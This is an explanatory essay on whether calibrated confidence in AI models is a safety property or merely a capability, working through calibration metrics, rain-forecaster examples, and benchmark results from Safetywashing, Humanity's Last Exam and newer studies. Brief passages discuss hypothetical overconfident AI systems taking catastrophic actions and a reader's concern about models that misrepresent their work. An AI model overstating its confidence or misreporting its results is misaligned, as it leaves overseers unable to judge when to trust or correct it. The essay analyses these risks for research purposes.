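# Does calibrated uncertainty make AI systems safer, or only more capable?

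## What is calibrated uncertainty, and why is its place in AI safety disputed?

Most AI models attach probabilities to what they produce. An image classifier gives a probability to each possible label, a forecasting model gives one to an event, and a language model can write one next to its answer. A model is calibrated when these probabilities match how often it is right. If it gives 70% confidence to each of a thousand answers and about 700 of them are correct, a user can treat 70% as the chance that such an answer is correct.

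AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from causing harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Several research agendas in the field list calibration as a goal, on the grounds that a system that signals doubt when it is likely to be wrong gives people a chance to step in. Others argue that calibration is simply part of predicting well, which serves harmful goals as readily as benign ones, and that developers who want better products would work on it without help from safety researchers.

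Whether calibrated uncertainty counts as safety or capability work matters because safety researchers have limited time and money, and because a company that presents a routine performance gain as safety progress misrepresents how much risk remains. Yet few people have argued the question in print, and several of the published objections come from writers who report them without endorsing them.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

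A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct. Researchers read it from the model's output probabilities or ask the model to state it in words or numbers. A model is calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of its answers that are correct matches that level. It is overconfident if its confidence is higher than the share that are correct.

Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a classifier that estimates the chance of disease from retinal scans. If it is calibrated, half of the scans it rates at 50% show disease, as do 80% of those it rates at 80%. A doctor would probably order different tests for a patient at 30% than for one at 0.1%, but the classifier would label neither scan as likely diseased, so the probability is more informative than the label. An underconfident system is not much use, because it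 signals doubt about cases it handles well.

Two measures of calibration recur in the literature, and they can give opposite impressions of the same model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability, set them side by side. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error compares confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence:

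$$\text{RMS calibration error} = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\left[\left(\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid C=c)-c\right)^2\right]}$$

Here $C$ is the model's confidence in its answer $\hat{Y}$, and $Y$ is the correct answer. The average weights each confidence level by how often it occurs, and squaring gives large gaps extra weight. In practice, researchers group answers with similar confidence and compute one gap per group.

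The Brier score skips the grouping and compares each forecast directly with what happened:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p_{ik}-o_{ik}\right)^2$$

$N$ is the number of forecasts and $K$ is the number of possible outcomes. $p_{ik}$ is the probability that forecast $i$ gives to outcome $k$, and $o_{ik}$ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest. With two outcomes, the formula reduces to the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and 1 if it occurred or 0 if it did not. Lower values are better on both measures.

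Two forecasters cover the same 100 days, 70 of them rainy. Forecaster A gives a 70% chance of rain every day, which matches how often it rains, so A's calibration error is 0. A's Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Forecaster B gives a 99% chance of rain on 72 days, of which 68 turn out rainy, and a 1% chance on the other 28, of which 2 turn out rainy. It therefore rains on 94.4% of days in the first group and 7.1% in the second. B is overconfident in both groups, by about 0.046 and 0.061, for an RMS calibration error of about 0.05. But B's Brier score is about 0.059, far better than A's.

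A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. It lacks discrimination, the ability of a score to separate one kind of case from another, whatever the actual values of the scores. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If rainy days are the positive cases, A's AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing, and B's is 0.92.

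The Brier score rewards B because it mixes calibration with discrimination. Ren and colleagues write the split as follows:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\left[\left(\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid C=c)-c\right)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\left[\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid C=c)\left(1-\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y}=Y \mid C=c)\right)\right]}_{\text{refinement term}}$$

The first term is the squared RMS calibration error. The second, refinement, shrinks as the model becomes highly accurate. Refinement makes up all of A's score (0 + 0.21) and nearly all of B's (about 0.003 + 0.056). A developer could therefore report a falling Brier score over several generations of models whose calibration had not improved. Across the models that Ren and colleagues compared, the Brier score followed accuracy closely, while RMS calibration error hardly did.

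B's miscalibration is easy to correct afterwards. Someone with a record of the 100 days can replace every 99% with 94.4% and every 1% with 7.1%. This reduces the calibration error to 0, and B still predicts rain on the same days.

| Forecaster | Days forecast correctly | RMS calibration error | Brier score | AUROC, rainy against dry days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| B | 94 | 0.05 | 0.059 | 0.92 |
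| B with corrected numbers | 94 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.92 |

Whether correcting B's forecasts matters depends on the stakes. Suppose a site manager can cover a building site each morning at a cost of 1, and rain on an uncovered site costs 50. Covering is worthwhile whenever the chance of rain exceeds 2%. With B's original numbers, the manager leaves the site open on the 28 days marked 1%, rain falls on two of them, and the total bill is 72 + 100 = 172. With the corrected numbers, the manager covers the site every day and pays 100. A's forecasts also lead to a bill of 100, so at these stakes a forecaster who cannot tell one day from another is less costly than a skilled but overconfident one. If rain on an open site costs 10 instead of 50, B's forecasts lead to a bill of 92, with or without the correction, compared with 100 for A's. In this example, calibration matters when a rare error is expensive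 and the stated probability determines whether anyone guards against it.

Correcting B's confidence does not show which of its answers are wrong. B answers "rain" or "dry" with 99% confidence every day, and it is wrong on six days. Suppose a rule hands the forecast to a person whenever confidence falls below 95%. With B's original numbers, the rule would never hand over a forecast. With the corrected numbers, 94.4% for rain and 92.9% for dry, it would hand over every forecast. Calibration gives the overall error rate, but an overseer deciding which answers to check also needs discrimination, meaning confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. B has almost none, even though it separates rainy days from dry ones very well. Much of the safety case depends on this kind of discrimination, and writers on both sides often use "calibration" loosely to cover both properties.

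### Chance and lack of knowledge

A single probability also doesn't show where the doubt comes from. Before a fair coin is tossed, 50% is the best estimate anyone can give for heads. After it has landed under a cup, 50% is still right for someone who hasn't looked, but looking would remove the doubt. Researchers call the first uncertainty aleatoric (from chance) and the second epistemic (from lack of knowledge). Most of forecaster A's doubt is epistemic, because B's record shows that someone with better information could tell most of the rainy days from the dry ones in advance.

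The difference matters for safety because it changes what the system should do. A system that lacks knowledge can ask a person, gather data or wait. When the outcome is pure chance, asking doesn't help, and the system has to choose an action whose failure would be tolerable. Calibration alone does not distinguish the two situations, since 50% is a calibrated forecast in both.

A model's lack of knowledge is most dangerous when an input is unlike its training data, or "out-of-distribution". Rudner and Toner describe a classifier that reads handwritten digits in postal codes. It assigns a probability to each of the ten digits, and the probabilities must sum to one. Even if a squashed bug covers the page, the classifier must divide its probability among the digits, because it has no "none of the above" option. Adding one does not solve the problem, because developers typically lack data that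 represent everything that might fall under it.

### The case for calibration as a safety property

Dario Amodei and colleagues made an early version of the case in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in discussing distributional change. This problem, more commonly called distribution shift, arises when the data a model meets in use differs from the data it was trained on. Their running example is a cleaning robot that has found harsh chemicals useful on factory floors and then does a lot of harm by using them in an office. They write that people face unfamiliar situations too, and that the key skill, which is rare, is to recognise one's own ignorance instead of assuming that old habits will carry over.

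The harm they describe has two parts. A medical classifier makes a wrong diagnosis, and it reports such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human review. If its confidence had fallen along with its accuracy, the same wrong diagnosis would have gone to a doctor. The classifier wouldn't have needed any more medical knowledge for that to happen, which is the strongest reason for treating calibration as separate from ability.

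*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides safety research into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering what a model pursues) and systemic safety (reducing the hazards around deployment). It puts calibration under monitoring. The paper argues that people who supervise a system have to know when to trust it and when to override it, or they may defer to it too much and cede control. Models can help by expressing uncertainty about inputs outside the range they can handle, but the paper notes that models at the time were often overconfident. It considers calibration on data unlike the training data a greater challenge than further gains on typical test data.

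Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), the fifth post in an Effective Altruism Forum sequence on what they call pragmatic AI safety, draws a comparison with chemical plants. If a plant's dials are out of calibration, workers learn to ignore them, and then ignore a real warning. Calibration is also useful without a human in the loop, the post adds, because engineers can program a system to fall back on a cautious default whenever its uncertainty passes some threshold. This safeguard is only as reliable as the system's estimate of its uncertainty. Calibration also makes it easier to combine several models, because each one's probabilities mean the same thing.

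Rudner and Toner state the hope most simply: a system that recognises where it is likely to fail could be useful where it performs well and harmless where it does not. They are also the most careful about how far current methods fall short of this. A self-driving car trained in San Francisco has probably never encountered snow. If its engineers know it will be used in Boston in winter, they can prepare, but they cannot prepare for changes that nobody foresees. A model that is well calibrated in the laboratory is also not guaranteed to stay so on meaningfully different data. Rudner and Toner therefore warn against a false sense of confidence. Designers must allow for a model being highly confident but wrong when it encounters something outside its training and testing.

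That warning weakens the case more than its place near the end of a policy brief suggests. Every argument above is about novel situations, where mistakes are more likely and harder to spot, but calibration is best established in familiar ones. After months of ordinary use in which answers given with 95% confidence were right 95% of the time, a supervisor may trust that figure most when it stops being accurate. The agendas offer plausible mechanisms, but each depends on the probability staying informative under distribution shift and on a person or rule then acting on it.

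### Safety progress as distinct from capability

Deciding whether calibration belongs to safety or to capability requires a way to distinguish the two. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to analysing how research affects the risk of human extinction or permanent decline, describes general capabilities as a model's accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems, decisions in typical environments and similar abilities. It argues that these capabilities have mixed effects on safety, because a more intelligent model avoids more blunders but can also act more destructively or serve a malicious user better.

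A safety method can also raise a model's general capabilities, a side effect that Hendrycks and Mazeika call a capabilities externality. Suppose one team improves a model's safety score without changing its general ability, while another reaches the same score by making the model more capable overall. The first team has clearly improved safety, but the second may not have, because the extra ability brings its own dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to aim for the first result, or at least to improve safety by more than it would have improved anyway.

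Ren and colleagues use the term differential safety progress for technical improvements that raise a system's safety properties more than its other attributes. In ordinary computing, they note, it is fairly easy to tell a faster program from a more secure one. If speed and security were as entangled as capability and safety are in AI, a company could pass off a gain in speed as security research. They call the AI version of this mistake safetywashing, whether it is deliberate or innocent.

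Hendrycks and Mazeika treat calibration as one part of truthfulness, which many researchers consider a safety goal. A model can become more truthful by becoming more accurate, better calibrated or more honest, where honesty means asserting only what the model holds to be true. Because accuracy is a general capability, they advise researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty. The rain example supports this advice, since correcting B's numbers changed none of B's forecasts. Woodside and Hendrycks likewise point out that many calibration methods adjust a finished model's probabilities without changing its accuracy or internal representations.

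This part of the argument is weaker than it looks. Rescaling a classifier's probabilities leaves its accuracy unchanged if its only job is to name the right label. But when someone acts on the probabilities, better ones lead to better results, as they did for the site manager, whose losses fell from 172 to 100. Most people would call that reduction a safety gain if the units are injuries, but it looks like a performance gain if they are money. An AI agent that plans with its own probabilities could make the same reduction in pursuit of any goal.

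### The case against

The plainest published objections to calibration research come from two of its supporters, Woodside and Hendrycks. Their post lists criticisms that people make of each research area it covers, though they do not necessarily agree with them. Two of these criticisms concern calibration, which they cover under "interpretable uncertainty". The first is that calibration helps operators and inspectors but does not directly reduce the hazards in the model itself. A model with a dangerous aim keeps that aim, however well its probabilities match the facts. The second is that many of the benefits come indirectly, through people and institutions, and that researchers should support only work with a direct effect.

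In the authors' own ratings, calibration gets two out of three for importance, while honesty, anomaly detection and the avoidance of power-seeking each get three. It gets one out of three for neglectedness because many people already work on it, perhaps about three times as many as work on anomaly detection. But the post rates calibration against adversaries, who choose inputs to mislead the model, as highly neglected. So even writers who count calibration as a safety property did not consider it a top priority for additional researchers.

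Hendrycks and Mazeika answer the demand for direct effects by treating risk as the product of a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. A chemical plant can save lives by using less toxic materials (less hazard), building far from a town (less exposure) or issuing protective clothing (less vulnerability). Monitoring mainly reduces exposure. Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that accidents in complex systems seldom have one root cause, and they count operators who ignore warning signs among the contributing factors. The first criticism is therefore accurate as a description, but it does not show that calibration fails to reduce risk. It is strongest when applied to systems that pursue harmful ends competently, because an accurate report of a 98% chance of success is not reassuring if success would cause harm.

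Ren and colleagues confirm that there has been little debate about calibration. For most of the areas in their study, they list intuitive arguments on both sides. They omit these lists for calibration because the topic "has not been as debated", and remark only that most arguments against it call it "too easy or not sufficiently important", without saying who makes them. Dan Hendrycks is an author of this study, the 2021 agenda, the risk analysis and the forum post, so one circle of researchers wrote much of the case for calibration and also recorded much of the case against it.

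The claim that calibration is "too easy" is half right. On familiar data, anyone with a record of past forecasts can make corrections like the two substitutions for B. But those substitutions would be useless if the climate changed, and Hendrycks and colleagues, like Rudner and Toner, describe calibration on unfamiliar data as an unsolved problem.

Neither "too easy" nor "not important enough" means that calibration is a capability. That claim appears only in informal writing. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had run into trouble with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and asked how anyone could tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that cannot assess its work accurately. Ideally a model would report that it lacks an ability, the reader wrote, "but that in itself is a capability that today's models largely lack". The comment has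 no experiment behind it, but it identifies a real difficulty. Judging whether one's own answer is sound takes some of the same knowledge as finding the answer, and if the overlap is large, self-assessment should improve as models do.

A sharper exchange followed a post in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of short notes on the forum LessWrong. Hua argues that overconfidence in early transformative AI, meaning the first systems able to change the world on a large scale, is a neglected and existential problem. Such a system might build a superintelligence or design new institutions after wrongly concluding that the result would be safe. It could do so without bad intent, so research that looks for bad intent would miss the problem.

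One commenter rejected this outright, arguing that an AI capable enough to be frightening would notice its own overconfidence after a few bad experiences and work out how to correct it. On this view, safety researchers who work on overconfidence are fixing "minor capability problems" in hypothetical stupid machines. Another participant replied that the first dangerous systems might be far from optimal at learning from mistakes. They might notice their overconfidence and still be unable to remove it without losing more elsewhere. A further comment was that overconfidence also makes an AI less capable, because it leads the AI to start plans that end in disaster for itself.

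Hua and the first critic disagree mostly about timing. Both can accept that overconfident machines make catastrophic mistakes and that sufficiently able machines would eventually correct themselves, but they differ on whether this correction will come before the first system whose mistakes cannot be undone. If it does not, calibration could be a capability in every technical sense and still deserve safety researchers' attention in the meantime. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this by defining the field as focused on problems that greater capabilities can be expected to worsen, or that are otherwise likely to become harder within the decade.

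### What would settle the classification

Arguments of this kind can go on indefinitely, and Ren and colleagues found that verbal arguments predict poorly which safety measures are really capability measures. Answering the question requires evidence on three separate points.

One disputed question is whether calibration improves on its own as models become more capable. Researchers can test this by comparing many models and checking whether the more capable ones are also better calibrated. If they are, calibration will probably keep improving without special effort, and safety researchers would do better to work on something else. The choice of measure can decide the result. A study that relies on the Brier score will find a strong link to accuracy almost by construction, because the score partly measures accuracy. Woodside and Hendrycks expected some general advances in training to help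 calibration and others to harm it.

The reverse question is whether improving calibration raises general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that anyone who proposes a safety method measure its effect on both the safety goal and ordinary performance, such as accuracy on a standard image dataset or the score in a video game. Rescaling a classifier's probabilities has no effect on ordinary performance. For an agent that uses its own probabilities to choose actions, the game score is a better test than accuracy, because the agent could get better at achieving its goals while its accuracy stayed the same.

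Both comparisons could favour calibration and still leave its value for safety unproven. A property can be entirely independent of general capabilities and still have no benefit, and Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation with capabilities does not by itself show that a benchmark is good. Neither comparison would show whether calibration reduces harm in use, such as whether a doctor re-examines a flagged scan or an agent with low confidence stops before an irreversible step. A fair test would hold the model's accuracy fixed, change only its calibration, include inputs unlike the training data, and count the harmful outcomes.

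## Do models become better calibrated just by becoming more capable?

If more capable models are always better calibrated, safety researchers can leave calibration to the companies that build the models. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that capability and calibration are barely correlated, at least when calibration is measured by RMS calibration error. Calibration error does fall steadily as accuracy rises on a prominent leaderboard of newer models, but most of that fall is an arithmetic consequence of the higher accuracy.

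### Separating a safety score from an ability score

Ren and colleagues start by measuring general ability. They collect many language models' scores on 12 benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that no benchmark dominates just because its scores are more spread out.

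They then apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the rest, so a single combination accounts for much of the variation. It covers 71% among 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions, and 78% among 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text. Each model's capabilities score is its position along this combination:

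$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

$B$ is the rescaled table, $PC_1$ contains the weights and $i$ is the model's index. Llama-3 70B Instruct, one of the strongest models in the study, scores 4.58, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scores −7.56.

The last step is to rank the models by capabilities score and by a safety benchmark, then compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if more capable models do worse on safety. Capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a correlation near that level adds little to an ordinary capability test. Ren and colleagues call any correlation below 40% low.

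Several well-known safety benchmarks fail this test. TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, has an 81.2% correlation with capabilities. For calibration, the study uses a simpler method, comparing models' calibration with their accuracy on the same questions. The language models answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, and 44 vision models labelled photographs from ImageNet.

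| Measure | Correlation with accuracy, language models | Correlation with accuracy, vision models |
|---|---|---|
| RMS calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |

A positive figure means more accurate models do better on the measure. The results barely changed when the researchers used other question sets or adjusted how sharply each model concentrates its probability on one option. The contrast was greater among base models, with figures of 2.5% for RMS calibration error and 98.6% for the Brier score.

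### Why the two measures disagree

The disagreement comes from the refinement term in the Brier score, and a short derivation shows how. Take all the answers to which a model gives confidence $c$, and suppose that a share $a$ of them are correct. Each correct answer adds $(1-c)^2$ to the score and each wrong one adds $c^2$, so the average is

$$a(1-c)^2 + (1-a)c^2 = (c-a)^2 + a(1-a).$$

Averaging $(c-a)^2$ over all levels of confidence gives the calibration term, and averaging $a(1-a)$ gives the refinement term. The stated confidence $c$ appears only in the calibration term, so refinement depends entirely on how often the answers are correct.

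Forecaster B from the rain example gives 99% confidence to its answer every day and is right on 94 days out of 100, so refinement makes up about 96% of its Brier score. Suppose a successor, C, is right on 98 days but gives only 90% confidence each time. C's calibration term is 0.0064 and its refinement term is 0.0196, for a Brier score of 0.026. That is less than half of B's 0.059, even though C is worse calibrated. The gap between confidence and accuracy, which here equals the RMS calibration error, is 8 points for C and 5 for B.

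The Brier score still works for comparing calibration methods on a single model, because accuracy then stays roughly constant. Ren and colleagues accept that use but doubt researchers would stick to it. They note that early researchers studying how well image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures proposed measures that controlled for general ability, but later work moved away from them. They recommend RMS calibration error because it removes accuracy by design.

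### What the 2024 result leaves open

The language result rests on only 26 models. With a sample that small, a rank correlation of 20% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −20% to 55%, so the data do not exclude a moderate link between capability and calibration. The strongest models tested were open models from early 2024, which are much less capable than today's systems. The test was also multiple-choice, so each model only had to spread its probability over a short list of options, whereas people who ask a chatbot a question usually get free text.

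A low correlation could also hide a real benefit of capability. The chat models in the study had an RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average than the base models, because post-training can distort confidence. If some developers' post-training does more damage than others', those differences could mask an improvement that comes with scale. Capability would then help calibration, but post-training could easily undo the gain.

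Nor does a comparison across models answer the reverse question, whether improving one model's calibration raises its general capabilities.

### Humanity's Last Exam and the constant 95%

The largest public record for newer models comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test of 2,500 expert-level questions with short, checkable answers. Each model gives an answer and states how confident it is. Scale AI, which built the test with the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, publishes each model's accuracy and RMS calibration error. At launch, accuracy was below 10% and calibration error was above 80 percentage points.

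In November 2026, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard listed 55 models and gave calibration errors for 53 of them. Across those 53, the rank correlation between high accuracy and low calibration error is 86%, calculated from the listed figures. That is more than four times the correlation that Ren and colleagues found, on the measure they recommend.

But a model's calibration error can fall without the model learning anything about its own reliability. If a model gives 95% confidence to every answer, all its answers fall into one group, so its calibration error is 95 minus its accuracy. A version that gets 5% of the questions right has an error of 90 points. A later version that gets 45% right and still gives 95% every time has an error of 50 points, only because it knows more about the subjects in the exam.

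The table below compares ten real models with this imaginary baseline. Most of the names and scores come from the online encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which reproduces Scale AI's results as of May 2026. AgentWiki's *Humanity's Last Exam* page identifies Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 by their accuracy. The margin is the number of points by which a model beats the constant 95%.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error of a constant 95% | Margin |
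|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 46.4 | 51 | 48.6 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 44.3 | 38 | 50.7 | 12.7 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 40.6 | 50 | 54.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 37.5 | 57 | 57.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 36.2 | 47 | 58.8 | 11.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 34.4 | 46 | 60.6 | 14.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 24.4 | 67 | 70.6 | 3.6 |
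| GLM 4.5 (Z.ai) | 8.3 | 79 | 86.7 | 7.7 |
| Mistral Medium 3 (Mistral AI) | 4.5 | 77 | 90.5 | 13.5 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | 4.4 | 80 | 90.6 | 10.6 |

Calibration error falls by more than 25 points from the bottom of the table to the top, but the margin over the baseline shows no such trend. Mistral Medium 3 answers fewer than one question in twenty correctly, yet it beats the baseline by slightly more than GPT-5.4 Pro does, which is almost ten times as accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have had a lower calibration error if it had stated 95% confidence in every answer.

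The same pattern holds across the full leaderboard. Of the 53 models, 51 beat the baseline of always stating 95% confidence, by a median of 10.6 points. But the rank correlation between a model's margin over that baseline and its accuracy is only 11%, so subtracting the baseline removes nearly all of the apparent link between capability and calibration.

Comparing models over time is no more encouraging. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard of August 2025, the most accurate model got 25.3% right with a calibration error of 50, nearly 20 points better than the baseline. The November 2026 leader gets 54.8% right with an error of 39, about 1 point better than the baseline. The August table also included a model with 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34. Seventeen models with higher accuracy than that now have a published calibration error, and only one has an error below 34.

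That model gets 46.5% of the questions right, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its calibration error is 20 points, compared with Gemini's 51. Accuracy therefore doesn't explain the difference in calibration.

Even the margin over the baseline is a poor measure of self-knowledge. RMS calibration error can never be smaller than the gap between a model's average confidence and its accuracy, so a model with 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20 must have an average confidence of at most 66.5%, far below 95%. But a model could get there by giving every answer 66% confidence, and a constant 46.5% would even reduce the error to 0, like forecaster A's constant 70%. The leaderboard doesn't report AUROC, so we can't tell from it whether any of these models separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

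The way the exam was built also raises calibration errors. According to Scale Labs, short-answer questions qualified only if several leading models of the time got them wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. If the organisers keep only the 200 it missed, its calibration error on the published exam is 80 points. Later models had no part in this filtering, although they may make some of the same mistakes as the models that did. Part of the decline in calibration error since the launch may therefore come from the filter affecting later models less.

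Mistakes in the answer key have the opposite effect for the best models, making them look more overconfident than they are. A correct answer given with 95% confidence counts as overconfident if the official answer is wrong. Scale Labs expects leading models to reach a "noise ceiling" on the original questions, and describes a continually corrected version as the way to get past it. Both problems are reasons not to read the absolute numbers as error rates for everyday use, but neither explains a 31-point gap between two equally accurate models.

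### A safety index that rewards accuracy

The Center for AI Safety also uses calibration error on this exam as a safety measure. Its Risk Index averages six tests of high-risk behaviour, including "Humanity's Last Exam - Miscalibration", on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer (*AI Safety Newsletter #66*). The other tests cover help with dual-use virology, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), lying under pressure, and harmful or deceptive conduct in text-based games. When the newsletter was published, Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 33.6.

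Most of the researchers who wrote *Safetywashing* work at the same organisation, and the miscalibration score looks bad by that paper's standard. The score's 86% correlation with accuracy is higher than the 81.2% for which *Safetywashing* faults TruthfulQA. *Safetywashing* also recommends that every new safety evaluation report its correlation with capabilities, but the newsletter gives none for any of the six tests.

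Higher accuracy alone can lower a model's Risk Index substantially. If a model's accuracy rises by 30 points while it keeps giving 95% confidence, its calibration error falls by 30 points. If that error enters the index's average directly, the index falls by 5 points with no change in how the model handles uncertainty.

One argument for keeping the score is that an index of this kind mostly ranks leading models against each other. Among the 18 models above 20% accuracy, the rank correlation is only 37%, just inside the range that Ren and colleagues call low. But this result depends on one model, which has 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34. Without it, the correlation rises to 59%.

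A better defence is that the score measures a risk to users. A model that gives 95% confidence misleads people less if it is right 45% of the time than if it is right 5% of the time. That improvement reduces the total risk from wrong answers, but it isn't differential safety progress, since the developer could have achieved it by training a larger model without thinking about calibration. Publishing the margin over a constant 95%, or an AUROC, beside the raw error would show readers which kind of improvement was made.

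### Equal accuracy, unequal calibration

In *ConfidenceBench*, a smaller and more controlled test, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 recent models 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions required spatial reasoning, a quarter exact calculation and a quarter the recall of particular words from well-known books. The rest were about details that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A well-calibrated model should report about 25% confidence on those, because a guess has a one in four chance of being right.

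The paper concludes that accuracy and calibration "diverge substantially". Its main example is that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is the most accurate model, with 82.7% correct, while Claude Opus 4.6 is the best calibrated, with 76.0% correct. But the paper ranks calibration by Brier score, and both models score 0.103 to three decimal places. The remaining difference is well within the variation between repeated runs.

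The full results suggest the opposite. Across the 15 models, accuracy has a rank correlation of 91% with the Brier score, largely as the derivation implies. The paper also reports an 81% correlation between accuracy and expected calibration error, which is the plain average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy and has no refinement term. This is the best evidence among the newer studies that capability and calibration improve together, but it comes from only 15 models, three of which are GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort. The baseline problem also applies, because an overconfident model's gap narrows whenever it gets more answers right.

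Models with similar accuracy can differ considerably in calibration. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answer about 70% of the questions correctly, but Nano's expected calibration error is 0.083 and Gemini's is 0.198. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got 70.5% right, with a calibration error of 0.053, lower than any model's. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is newer than both Gemini 2.5 models but worse calibrated.

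*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to holding accuracy fixed. The researchers asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death from the person's sex and current minimum age, and to state the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They could compare each stated probability directly with the true one, which comes from American life tables. Lifespans can't be predicted exactly, so even the best possible guesses would fall within the given range only 56.8% of the time on average.

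Nearly all the models came close to that ceiling. The five reasoning models, which developers market for working through problems step by step, averaged 54.2%, and the six ordinary chat models averaged 52.8%. Yet the expected calibration error was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the chat models. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 94% for the reasoning models and 48% for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 succeeded 53.0% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 79.8%.

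This is good evidence that calibration is distinct from accuracy on a given task, but weaker evidence that it is distinct from capability in general. Reasoning models tend to be more capable, and the task's low ceiling means that this can show only in their probabilities. Estimating how likely an 80-year-old man is to die within a certain range of years is also a statistics problem. A model may solve it by reasoning well about life tables, which it may have seen in training, without any particular insight into its own weaknesses.

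### Confidence at the edge of ability

Michael and colleagues also found that the models showed the hard–easy effect, which psychologists have observed in people. Across all the question sets, the models gave 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The overconfidence was concentrated in hard tasks, such as logic problems from a law-school entrance exam, while most models were underconfident on easy science questions. In the lifespan task, the models gave 34.2% confidence to guesses that had to fall within one year and were right 9.6% of the time. With a range of 20 years, their confidence rose only to 80.5%, while their success rate reached 92.0%.

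A fixed exam gets easier for each new generation of models, so because of the hard–easy effect, overconfidence on it should shrink even if confidence responds to difficulty as weakly as before. The lower calibration error may not carry over to the harder work people give the new models. A fair test of whether capability brings calibration would therefore use harder questions for more capable models.

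In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, including only those it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. In August 2026 the model estimated its probability of success on each one, then worked on them until the start of September with access to the literature and computing tools. The researchers excluded 13 entries, mostly because someone had already solved the problem or the statement was faulty. They accepted a solution only if it had a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, though some of the proofs assume certain geometric facts.

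On the remaining 87 conjectures, the model's average forecast was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions. It found nine, or 10%.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average forecast | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving 50% to everything. Splitting the score by these bands gives a calibration term of about 0.267 and a refinement term of about 0.083, so calibration makes up roughly three quarters of the score, compared with about 4% for forecaster B. Ren and colleagues found a strong link between the Brier score and accuracy, which holds for models whose confidence roughly matches their results but would not hold for a group of models as overconfident as this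 one.

The forecasts were somewhat informative about which conjectures the model would solve, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time could therefore start with the conjectures that had the highest forecasts.

But the gain is modest and uncertain. Replacing each forecast with the success rate of its band would lower the Brier score to about 0.083, but giving every conjecture 10.3% would already achieve 0.093. With only nine successes, an AUROC of 0.714 is compatible with anything from almost no discrimination to very good discrimination. The successes also weren't independent, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

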